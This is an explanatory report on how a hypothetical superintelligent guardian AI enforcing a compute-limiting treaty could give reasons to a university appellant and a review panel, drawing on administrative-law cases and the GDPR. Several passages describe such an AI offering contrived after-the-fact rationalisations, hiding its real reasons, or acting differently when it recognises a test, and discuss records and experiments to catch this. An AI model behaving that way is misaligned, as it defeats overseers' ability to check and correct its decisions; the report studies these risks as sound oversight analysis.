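# Explaining a Superintelligent Enforcer's Decisions to Appellants and Reviewers

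## What is a guardian AI, and what would explaining its decisions involve?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical superintelligent system, far more capable than any person or institution, with authority to block or penalize certain dangerous acts but no wider power to govern. The idea comes from a long debate about technologies that let a small group do enormous harm, and about whether human regulators would be quick enough to stop them. Such a system will sometimes stop people it shouldn't, and they will want to know why. The appellant is the person, firm or state that a decision constrains and that challenges it. The reviewer is the human judge, panel or official who decides the challenge. Both depend on a statement of reasons, which sets out the facts, the rule and the link between them. The difficulty is that the AI giving those reasons is much more intelligent than the appellant or the reviewer.

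### Three versions of the idea

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design study for benevolent AI, describes an early version of a guardian AI called the "sysop scenario", after the system operator who looks after a shared computer. In this scenario, a superintelligence becomes the operating system for the Solar System, and people can do as they like with the matter they own until they try to harm somebody. Yudkowsky argued that a world of many independent superintelligences would eventually produce either an aggressor that took over its neighbours or a closed society whose rulers tortured their subjects while nobody outside could intervene.

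In a footnote, Yudkowsky described someone who tries to turn a piece of matter into a laser aimed at a house and gets an "illegal operation" error. He admitted that the picture was wildly anthropomorphic, and meant it only to show that a very powerful system need not meddle. Still, the blocked person receives only a refusal, with no finding of fact and nowhere to take a complaint. Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, a mailing-list message from that March, had already objected to a machine that would tell owners what they could not do with their own resources, and preferred freedom at the risk of destruction to safety in a cage. Later that day Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, told another correspondent that nobody would program the arrangement in. He said a benevolent superintelligence would choose it if it judged that people were better off that way, and would drop it if they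 were not. An appellant could not hold such a system to its mandate, because the system would have set the mandate itself.

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a guardian AI that would be only as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. Its makers would give it fixed goals, including handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would have worldwide surveillance, a large force of robots, and a mandate to help end disease and scarcity and to suppress technologies that threatened its work. Two of its goals come close to a right of appeal. The nanny would have a strong inhibition against actions that most people would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would have to stay open-minded when thoughtful humans suggested that it was misreading its goals. But the nanny would judge those suggestions itself, and Goertzel conceded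 that it might also misread the instruction to be open-minded.

The version closest to a guardian AI is the most recent. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, set out a specification of "bounded superintelligent authority" in order to test it against political theory, without claiming that anyone could or should build it. An arrangement qualifies only if it meets all five of these conditions:

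1. An artificial system whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution, across a broad range of matters relevant to governing, holds a defined role within a structure of several levels of government.
2. A constitution limits its authority to a specified domain, such as verifying compliance with a treaty.
3. National, regional and local institutions keep full authority over everything they have not explicitly delegated.
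4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, by means that the constitution lays down.
5. The arrangement needs periodic reauthorisation.

None of the five bounds requires the system to give reasons. But the people who are allowed to suspend or renew its role need some basis for deciding, and a reviewer who hears a single appeal exercises the same kind of control on a small scale. Rost doubts that the bounds would constrain a system so much more capable than its overseers, and argues that its authority would be illegitimate if citizens could not follow its reasoning.

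The heads of AI companies now openly disagree about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI at all. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that executives at other companies were rebuking a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should give up some decision-making power to such systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a particular task.

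### A halted computing job

Suppose a group of states has signed a treaty limiting the training of AI models, and a guardian AI enforces it. The guardian halts a job on a university's computing cluster and bars the university from using large clusters for a year. The university says the job was climate modelling and appeals to a panel of human reviewers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains the full text of a draft treaty on which the one in the invented case is modelled. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100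 chips, including every supercomputer, would have to be in a monitored facility. A technical body could pause a run that showed worrying signs and grant exceptions for work such as medical technology. Human inspectors and officials would enforce the draft treaty. The invented case replaces them with a guardian AI and adds the one-year bar.

Suppose the university's cluster has the power of 2,000 H100s and the guardian stepped in after nine days. The draft rates each chip at 989 trillion operations a second, so a cluster running at full speed would have performed about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations by then, 50% more than the limit allows. The two sides can agree on that total but disagree about whether the operations were for a climate simulation, which is lawful at any size, or a training run, which is unlawful at this size.

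Such a mix-up is quite possible. Scientific computing sometimes runs on the same chips as AI, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out, although an observer can probably tell the two apart. In the experiment behind *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), a chip's power draw was enough to distinguish AI training from the running of finished models and from non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, which leaves three classifications in a hundred wrong. A guardian would have other evidence and ought to do better, but it would be watching so many jobs that even a low error rate could produce many mistakes.

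### What the appellant needs, and what the reviewer needs

The university needs to know what to contest or change. If the guardian relied on power draw, the university can produce its logs and have an engineer testify that this ocean model draws power in the same pattern as a training run. If the guardian relied instead on training software that the university bought last spring, the logs are irrelevant, and the university needs to find out who ordered the software.

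A university that cares more about getting back to work than about winning its appeal may instead want a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. For example, the guardian would have let the job run if the university had declared it beforehand and let an inspector read the code. This is useful to the university, but it gives the panel almost no evidence about whether the halt was correct, because a guardian that halted every undeclared job, legitimate or not, could accurately give the same explanation.

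The panel has to decide whether the decision was right and lawful. It needs to know whether the job was training, whether the treaty empowered the guardian to impose a bar, and why the bar was set at a year when a month might have been enough. Legal systems have their own standards for how fully a decision-maker must answer such questions, but under any of them the panel needs checkable answers, meaning that a less capable reviewer can reliably tell a correct claim from a false one. An answer that the panel's engineers can check after three weeks in a secure room may still be of no practical use to the university. The interests of the panel and the university can even conflict. If the guardian tells the university exactly which feature of the power trace revealed the job, it also tells the next offender what to disguise, whereas the panel could hear the same evidence in private.

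### The real reason and a good reason

A faithful explanation describes what produced the decision. A justification gives reasons that support the decision, whether or not they produced it. With human officials the two are often the same, or people assume they are.

Suppose the guardian halted the job because of a pattern across the university's chip purchases, recent hiring and electricity bills. When the panel asks for reasons, the guardian points to the job's power trace, which does look like training. The trace supports the halt, and might be enough to support it on its own, but it played no part in the decision. If the guardian presents the trace as its reason, it is giving the panel an after-the-fact rationalisation, a justification made up after the decision and offered as the reason for it.

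How much this matters depends on what the panel wants to know. If its engineers find a half-trained language model on the university's disks, the halt was correct, whatever triggered it. But a panel usually cares about other halts too. Suppose the pattern in the hiring data was the nationality of three new researchers. The panel would want to know that, because the same pattern will lead to a halt at another laboratory with nothing incriminating on its disks. The university could also object, since it could spend its whole appeal disputing a power trace that the guardian never needed.

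### Reasoning that people cannot see, and reasoning that they cannot follow

Rost distinguishes two obstacles that are easy to confuse, opacity and incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque when it is hidden because people lack access to it or the tools to read it, and incomprehensible when people could not follow it even with full access.

Rost's example of opacity without incomprehensibility is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided that they received warnings about its limits. The judges could not see how the program reached its scores because the developer claimed trade secret protection, but a competent analyst could have explained the simple statistical model behind them in an afternoon. Present AI systems are opaque because the tools to explain them are lacking.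 Their developers have every number inside them, yet, as Scher and colleagues put it, no one can say with any certainty why an AI made a particular choice. Better tools might remove this opacity but would not remove incomprehensibility, which Rost explains by contrast with a human judge's 200-page opinion. The opinion is difficult, but a diligent reader can eventually understand it because reader and judge have the same kind of mind.

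In the university's case, the reasoning is opaque if the treaty authority keeps the guardian's records secret, or if it publishes them but nobody can interpret the numbers. The reasoning is incomprehensible if good tools lay out every step and the panel still cannot follow it, perhaps because the conclusion depends on weighing millions of faint signals or on concepts that people do not have.

Rost expects such a system to be incomprehensible, because a superintelligence limited to reasoning that humans can follow would lose the advantage for which they gave it the job. This conclusion seems hasty for a decision like the halt. Engineers already count operations and recognise training programs, and a superintelligence could do both faster without using methods that humans can't follow. The one-year bar is more likely to be incomprehensible. It may rest on a forecast of what the university's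 researchers would build if they kept their access, and the grounds for that forecast might well be beyond any panel's understanding. A single decision can therefore contain a part that is at worst opaque and a part that is incomprehensible. Rost acknowledges that the classification matters a good deal, because if the obstacle proves to be opacity, technical progress could resolve the problem of public justification without new political theory.

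### Understandable, true, checkable

The guardian's explanation could be clear, accurate or open to testing without being the other two, though people tend to expect a good explanation to be all three.

An explanation can be clear and still be wrong about the facts or about why the guardian acted. Everyone on a panel would understand the sentence "The job was a training run of 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations", but it would be false if the job was a climate model. Even if it were true, it could mislead the panel about the guardian's reasons if the guardian never classified the job and acted on the hiring data. A fluent explanation may make a panel less inclined to look for either fault.

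The guardian could instead give the panel a complete record of its internal computation. The record would be accurate and would include whatever produced the decision. But it would contain more numbers than the panel could read in a lifetime, and reading them would not help anyone understand why the job stopped.

Or the guardian could point the panel to a directory on the university's machines that holds the training code and a series of saved models, each a little better than the last. The engineers run the code and confirm that it trains a language model. The panel has then established the central fact without having to trust the guardian or understand how it thinks. It still doesn't know what first drew the guardian's attention, which may be acceptable for the halt. But the directory is not evidence for a one-year bar that depends on a forecast.

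### A guardian that tries to do its job

To limit the problem, this report assumes that the guardian is trying to carry out its mandate and is not pursuing some purpose of its own. Rost makes the same assumption and remarks that questions about governance are moot without it. This is a substantial assumption. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* records an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that making even a nanny AI safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI.

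Even a well-intentioned guardian's decisions would need review. It can be wrong about the facts, as any classifier of computing jobs sometimes will be, or right about the facts and mistaken about the rule. Suppose the university's climate model includes a neural network that approximates the behaviour of clouds, and part of the nine days was spent fitting it. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, and they concede that their definition of AI may be too broad. They would also presume that unauthorised AI development over the limits aims at superintelligence. A conscientious guardian might count the cloud network as prohibited training, or it might read the treaty in light of its purpose and let the job run. The review panel has to choose between those readings, and it cannot begin until it knows which one the guardian adopted.

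A mandate to prevent dangerous training does not include a mandate to be candid about it. A guardian devoted to the treaty might give the appeals panel a simpler, less faithful explanation because it thinks a faithful one would teach evaders too much or hold up less well on appeal. The panel cannot observe whether the guardian is loyal to its task, and it could receive the same well-written explanation from a guardian that is right, one that has made an honest mistake, or one with purposes of its own.

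## What does administrative law require a statement of reasons to contain?

Administrative law controls how public officials use their powers. Courts have spent decades reviewing decisions by officials who know far more than judges about land use, car safety or terrorist finance, and have developed rules about what those officials must put in writing. States writing the rules for an appeals panel would probably start with what their own courts require of officials, even though no national court would have jurisdiction over a guardian AI created by treaty.

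### Why officials have to give reasons

In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard a challenge from prisoners serving mandatory life sentences for murder. The Home Secretary had taken advice from the judges and decided how many years each prisoner would serve for punishment and deterrence, without explaining why. Lord Mustill wrote, "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." He rejected the government's argument that a prisoner could work out the reasons from the facts of the crime, which he already knew, because the prisoner did not know what the Home Secretary had made of those facts or what else was in the file. Similarly, the university in the invented case knows what its own job was doing but not what the guardian took the job to be.

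Lord Mustill gave two grounds for requiring reasons. The first was fairness to a prisoner for whom the length of the term had become the most important thing in life. The second, practical ground was that the courts could overturn an unlawful term, but a prisoner who knew only the crime and the number of years had almost no way to find out whether anything had gone wrong. He also held that prisoners must learn the gist of the judges' advice before the Home Secretary decided, so that they could correct a mistake in time. A guardian that has to stop a training run within minutes could not give the university that chance before the halt, but it could do so before imposing a one-year bar.

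English law still has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes impose one for many decisions, and courts imply one where fairness requires it. EU law goes further. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of the right to good administration. In *Kadi* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that people need the reasons to defend themselves and to decide whether it is worth going to court, and that the court needs them to review the decision.

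Having to write reasons also disciplines the decision-maker. An official who must write down why a permit should be refused may find no good reason and grant it. This works only if the writing can still change the decision. If the guardian decides first and a separate process then writes the explanation, the panel still gets a statement of reasons, but the duty to provide one has not improved the decision.

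### How much detail is enough

The House of Lords set out the usual British test in *South Bucks v Porter* (2004). Mrs Porter, a seriously ill Gypsy woman, was living without planning permission on land she owned in the Green Belt, where policy restricts building. A planning inspector let her stay because the hardship of moving her clearly outweighed the environmental harm. The Court of Appeal wanted a much fuller analysis, but the House of Lords thought the inspector had written enough. Lord Brown accepted that another inspector might have refused her, but saw "no mystery" about why this one had let her stay.

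In Lord Brown's summary of the law, reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must explain the conclusions on the main disputed issues and show how the decision-maker resolved any question of law or fact. They can be brief and need not mention every relevant consideration. They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker misunderstood the law or acted irrationally, and they should help an unsuccessful developer judge the chances of a different application. A challenge succeeds only if the inadequate reasons caused the challenger real prejudice.

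The guardian would have to explain why it thought the university's halted job was training a model rather than simulating the climate. If the university argued that its cloud network fell outside the treaty's definition of AI, the guardian would have to answer that too. It could ignore a dispute about the date on a chip invoice.

The British standard does not rise with the importance of the case, but Canada's does. In *Vavilov* (2019), an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. Canada's Supreme Court required a coherent chain of reasoning justified by the facts and the law, and it held that the reasons must reflect the stakes when a decision affects someone severely. Under this approach, the guardian would have to explain the one-year bar to the university more fully than an hour's pause. A British court might also require a fuller explanation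 of the bar, but only because the bar raises more issues.

*Kadi* is probably the closest precedent for a guardian's decision, because the measure was preventive and the evidence was secret. A UN committee had listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU kept his assets frozen based on the committee's short summary of reasons. The Court of Justice required "individual, specific and concrete reasons" and examined the five allegations one at a time. One allegation, that Kadi had owned Albanian firms that funnelled money to extremists, was too vague because the summary did not name the firms or the extremists or give any dates. The other four were specific enough. One of these was only that planning sessions for an attack might have taken place at a bank in which Kadi held shares, but an authority may act on a suspicion if it states the suspicion precisely.

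All four then failed on the evidence. Kadi had answered them in detail, and the authorities produced nothing to support three of them. The fourth concerned an appointment he had made in 1992, which was too old to justify keeping him on the list in 2008. The Court held that the authority had to show that its reasons were well founded, and that Kadi did not have to prove them unfounded. One specific, proven and sufficient reason would have been enough to uphold the listing. But the European Commission, which had made the decision, had never seen any evidence beyond the summary. Human officials who pass on a guardian's conclusions without its evidence would likewise have no evidence to give the appeals panel.

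The Court also allowed judges to see evidence too sensitive to show the appellant. They may consider whether giving the appellant a summary would be enough, and take into account that the appellant could not respond to the evidence itself. A panel could treat details of how the guardian detects hidden training runs in much the same way.

American courts require an agency to examine the relevant data and show "a rational connection between the facts found and the choice made", a test from *State Farm* (1983) that the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Judges may not substitute their own preferences for the agency's. In *State Farm*, a road safety regulator had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the belts would work, but it never explained why it had not required airbags alone. A guardian would leave the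 same kind of gap if it proved that the training run took place but did not explain why it chose a one-year bar over a one-month bar.

These tests suit a reviewer who has to judge a document, but a superintelligence would be very good at drafting documents. Lord Bridge, whom the House of Lords quoted in *South Bucks*, worried that excessive legalism would test officials' drafting skill rather than the substance of their reasoning.

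### The reasons must be the real ones

A statement can be specific, clear and well supported and still describe considerations that had nothing to do with the decision. *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) addresses one form of this problem by barring American courts from upholding an agency's decision on grounds the agency did not rely on when it acted. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had stopped a utility company's managers from benefiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. It believed that earlier court rulings required this, but the Supreme Court held that they did not. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order by appealing to its experience of such reorganisations, but the Court would not consider that argument because the Commission had not based the order on that experience.

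The rule keeps the decision with the body the legislature gave it to. If judges could uphold an order for reasons the agency's lawyers thought of later, the lawyers and judges would be making the decision. The rule does not guarantee the challenger a better outcome. The Commission reconsidered, reached the same result on the new ground, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

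English courts are also suspicious of late reasons. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to British government lawyers, UK Supreme Court Justice Sales (2025) explained that even an honest official may reconstruct a decision to answer the challenge against it. Officials who had to give reasons at the time therefore cannot ordinarily change or expand them later. Courts are more flexible when nobody gave reasons at the outset, and Sales would extend some of that flexibility to automated systems, because producing reasons immediately could slow them down. A guardian would hardly need this flexibility, since it could write a full statement before the halt took effect.

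But a rule about timing excludes only rationalisations written late. A guardian could base its decision on the university's hiring, then immediately write a paragraph about the power trace and attach it to the halt order.

In *Department of Commerce*, the agency gave its reason when it made the decision, but the reason was false. In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, decided that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Supreme Court found the choice reasonable and supported by the evidence, but sent the decision back because the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". Courts and the public are supposed to be able to scrutinise an agency's reasons, and the majority thought that accepting invented ones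 would defeat the purpose of review.

The majority kept this rule narrow. Judges should ordinarily consider only the official's explanation and the existing record, and they may look into an official's mental processes only after a strong showing of bad faith. They may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had others. If the guardian halted the job because of both the power trace and other data but mentioned only the trace, the panel might uphold its statement under this rule, although it could still object if one of the unstated reasons was unlawful. If someone could prove that the trace played no part, the statement would fail.

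Four of the nine justices rejected even this. Justice Thomas wrote that the Court had never struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity, and he predicted endless litigation over officials' motives. Justice Alito denied that federal judges had any authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons", according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. *Kadi* also shows that a court can check a good deal without asking that question. The Court of Justice tested whether the stated reasons were true and sufficient, which would expose a false accusation but not a true one that the authority had used to hide its real reason.

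### How the Court could tell, and what it would need from a machine

The government's first file in the census case was incomplete. A later memo revealed that Ross had been considering the question for some time and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The government then agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, which showed that Ross had begun work on the question about a week after taking office. They contained no sign that he was considering voting rights at the time. His director of policy did not know why he wanted the question, but tried to "find the best rationale". The director first approached two immigration bodies, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General. Commerce officials helped to write the request,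 and the Justice Department then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

The Court could check Ross's explanation without knowing anything about his brain, by comparing it with the order of events and with what his colleagues had written to one another. Ross needed help to produce a request from another department, and the people who helped him left records. A guardian that gathers the evidence, makes the decision and writes the statement needs no help, so it may leave no records except those it writes itself.

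A panel would therefore need a record that the guardian could not edit, showing what evidence it consulted, when it reached its conclusion and when it drafted its reasons. If the guardian opened the power trace only after ordering the halt, the panel would have evidence comparable to Ross's lack of interest in voting rights. Engineers could also run experiments that are impossible with a cabinet secretary, such as giving a copy of the guardian the same file without the trace. If the copy still halts the job, the trace was not necessary to the decision, although it may have contributed. If the copy no longer halts the job when engineers change the nationalities of the three new researchers, the panel has found a reason that the statement left out. Both experiments assume that the copy behaves as the original did and does not change its behaviour because it recognises a test.

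Sometimes a single case isn't enough to show what a system is doing. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, discussed *Bridges* (2020), in which a man challenged South Wales Police's use of automated facial recognition. Over about a year, the system produced 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. The alerts were wrong for 82% of the women they picked out and 66% of the men. A police officer testified that he had seen no bias. The Court of Appeal held that the police had not done enough to check for bias, because they did not know what faces the supplier had used to train the system and had deleted the data of everyone who passed the cameras without triggering an alert. Likewise, a university that suspects discrimination would need to know which similar laboratories the guardian had left alone. The supplier in *Bridges* had kept its training data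 secret on grounds of commercial confidentiality, and Williams suggested that a regulator could inspect such data privately and certify the system.

The burden of proof also matters, because an appellant can hardly make a strong showing of bad faith against a machine before seeing any of its records. In British judicial review, a duty of candour requires a public authority to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning even when they hurt its case. Sales would apply that duty before the case begins when an automated system made the decision. He would also let courts hear more expert evidence and, where there are signs of a systemic fault, require the authority to explain how the system works. A guardian's own answers to such questions might not be true, though people also often misreport their reasons.

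### Can a machine meet these duties?

In *Thoughts on the Black Box*, Slosser (2022) argued that machines should meet the existing human standard, "no more, no less". Courts do not ask how an official's brain produced a decision, so Slosser saw no need for them to ask how an algorithm's mathematics did. To contest a decision, an appellant needs its legal basis in ordinary language. Slosser and his colleagues proposed a check modelled on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's written answers from a person's. A caseworker and an algorithm each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official chooses the more convincing draft without knowing which is which, then finalises it.

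The census case is the best reply to this argument. Under the existing standard for human decisions, courts already make some inquiry into what caused a decision, though they examine memos and meetings rather than neurons. A machine can meet that standard only if its records are good enough for the same inquiry. The blind comparison would not help here, because it rewards the more convincing draft, and a guardian's draft would presumably convince more often whether or not it was faithful. Slosser acknowledged that adopting today's standard might lock in explanations that are too thin, and limited the proposal mainly to routine cases with many precedents, such as benefit claims. Checking a computing job against a limit might become routine in this sense, but forecasting what a university would build next year would not.

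In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), the American legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr were optimistic that government use of machine learning could fit within existing law. On their approach, an agency can justify an automated decision largely by explaining what it designed the system to do and showing that the system does it well. This is attractive for a guardian because people might be able to verify its record without following its reasoning. But a good record does not settle an individual appeal. The power-draw classifier would have an excellent record, and the university would still want to know whether its job was one of the few the classifier got wrong. An advocate could reply that human inspectors also make mistakes and that few publish their error rates.

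Melanie Fink and Michèle Finck concluded in *Reasoned A(I)dministration* (2022) that the EU duty to give reasons is a useful starting point for decisions that rely on AI but leaves several matters unclear, and that neither data protection law nor the AI Act, then still a draft, filled the gaps. Courts have always worked out such duties case by case, as they did for prisoners in *Doody*, but that takes years, and a guardian might make a great many decisions before the first appeal reached judgment.

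Jennifer Cobbe, a British scholar on whom Sales draws, has questioned whether automated systems suit decisions that need individual discretion, because a system that applies one statistical model to everybody may miss what is unusual about a case. Sales adds that officials who hold that discretion may be acting unlawfully if they leave it to a machine without oversight. Cobbe's objection has less force against a guardian, which could probably attend to the details of a case more closely than any official. Sales's point about legal authority would still apply, so the treaty would have to state clearly that the decision belonged to the guardian.

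In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the American law professor Frank Pasquale opposes letting the machine do any of the reasoning. He relies on *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a bridge to Hindmarsh Island, near land that First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the minister to consider representations about the site, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to apply his own mind to what people had written. Justice Kiefel explained that a minister who reads only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the representations.

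Pasquale's modern example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. The system would analyse the hearing transcript and documents and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and a human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. A referee probably could not read the transcript in five minutes, so one who kept to the timetable would rely on a summary, much as the Australian minister did. Experts also warned that a court hearing a further appeal could not substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so an error the referee missed might become permanent.

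Pasquale allows automation for simple, low-stakes decisions such as fishing licences. For other decisions, he thinks the ruling should reflect real engagement with the case by a person who can understand what losing it would mean, and that a language model only simulates this by predicting the next word. But in *Tickner* it was the statute that gave the decision to a minister, and a treaty could give it to a guardian. The guardian would also read everything, whereas Pasquale concedes that it would be too much to expect a minister to read every page of the more than 700 pages of submissions in another Australian case. His objection to next-word prediction also does not apply to a system that, by definition, reasons better than people do. That leaves his moral claim about who should judge whom, which matters in practice because a human official who cannot follow the guardian's forecast cannot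 do the reasoning he requires. On his view, the guardian could at most recommend the one-year bar, and nobody should impose the bar unless a person could justify it.

### Two statements for the halted job

Suppose the treaty permits a bar of six to eighteen months for an undeclared training run. The first statement below is inadequate.

| Sentence | Legal element |
|---|---|
| "The guardian halted the university's job and barred it from large clusters for a year under the treaty." | Misses the rule. Under *South Bucks* the panel must be able to see how the guardian resolved any disputed question of law. |
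| "The job showed features consistent with prohibited training." | Misses the need for specific facts. It is as vague as the claim about unnamed Albanian firms in *Kadi*. |
| "The guardian considered the university's submissions and did not find them persuasive." | Misses the main disputed issue, which is whether the job was a climate simulation. |
| "Purchase records obtained since the appeal began confirm that the halt was correct." | Misses the *Chenery* rule, because the guardian did not have these records when it acted. |
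| "A one-year bar is proportionate to the risk." | Misses the connection between facts and choice that *State Farm* requires. |

The second is not much longer and would probably satisfy most of the courts discussed above.

| Sentence | Legal element |
|---|---|
| "At 14:05 on 3 March, having recorded these reasons, the guardian halted the job under the treaty's ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations." | Meets the requirements to identify the rule and to give reasons at the time. |
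| "The job had performed about 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, as the university accepts." | Meets the requirement to state the facts, and can be brief because nobody disputes this one. |
| "The university describes the job as a climate simulation, but its project directory contains code for training a language model and 41 successive saved versions of that model." | Meets the requirement to resolve the main disputed issue, with specific evidence that the panel's engineers can test, as *Kadi* requires. |
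| "The guardian first examined the job because of the university's chip purchases and electricity bills, and halted it because of the saved models." | Meets the rule in *Department of Commerce* if it is true. |
| "It chose twelve months because the university had concealed the run but had no earlier breach." | Meets *State Farm* by connecting the facts to the length of the bar, again if it is true. |
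| "The university may apply to shorten the bar if it admits inspectors and declares its future jobs." | Meets the *South Bucks* requirement to help the losing party judge its chances in a later application. |

The engineers can check the third sentence by examining the directory, but they cannot check the fourth and fifth that way. If the guardian had chosen a twelve-month bar because of its forecast of what the university would build, the fifth sentence would be as contrived as Ross's explanation, even though the university had concealed the run and the treaty did allow a year. The panel could not detect this from the wording and would have to look in the guardian's records.

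## Is there a right to an explanation of an automated decision?

The duty to give reasons binds public authorities, but private companies also use machines to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a phone contract. The main EU law on such decisions is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that it does.

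The GDPR protects only individuals, so the university in the invented case could not rely on it. One of its researchers might be able to, if the guardian barred that person by name. The regulation is still useful to anyone drafting a treaty, because courts applying it have had to work out what an explanation of an automated decision must contain and how much of it a company may keep secret.

### The text of the GDPR

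Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about automated decision-making when they obtain personal data, and Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and likely consequences for the person.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must supply its own safeguards, and much the same would apply to a guardian's treaty.

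None of these articles mentions an explanation. The word appears only in the preamble, where Recital 71 lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" among the proper safeguards. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create an obligation by itself.

The word "solely" in Article 22 also leaves a gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the article does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee just rubber-stamps it. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency that calculated scores for lenders, who made the final decision. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, explains that the score itself now counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on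 it. Without this rule, the agency could refuse to explain the score because the lender had made the decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. By the same logic, a treaty could not avoid the duty to explain by having an official sign whatever the guardian recommended.

### The argument over the text

In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) predicted that the GDPR would "effectively create" such a right. They welcomed it as a reason for computer scientists to design explainable algorithms.

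In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a 2017 paper on the GDPR, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi distinguished explaining how a system works in general, such as which factors it uses and how heavily it weighs them, from explaining why it reached a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, before any decision has been made, so they can only require the general kind of explanation. The three scholars thought Article 15 should mean the same thing because it uses the same words. The only remaining basis for a right to have a particular decision explained was Recital 71, which is not binding.

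Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that information is meaningful only if it helps the recipient use their rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation could be separated, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went into it can figure out why it produced its result.

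That is true of a simple points system, but a general description of a more complex one may reveal little about a single case. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts half the weight on income overall but rejects a particular applicant because of their credit history. The guardian could truthfully tell the university that it considers power draw, software and purchasing records, and the university would still not know which of them had stopped its job. According to Górski, an Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required companies to disclose only the general weights, but the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice in *SCHUFA* also wanted the reasons for the individual result.

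In *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale questioned whether the right to an explanation was worth fighting over, and asked whether people should have a "right to better decisions" instead. They thought most individuals lack the time, money and expertise to make much use of an explanation. A university with its own engineers could make more use of one than a loan applicant could, though perhaps not much more when a superintelligence made the decision.

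### A phone contract in Vienna

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case that settled much of this question, began when a mobile operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Yet the information the agency sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

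Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest, and lost in 2019. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided the agency had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing new. When CK challenged this, a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what she needed. The expert listed her data, the formula, the value the formula gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value, among other things. The expert also wanted the agency to release a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could test whether the agency's account was true.

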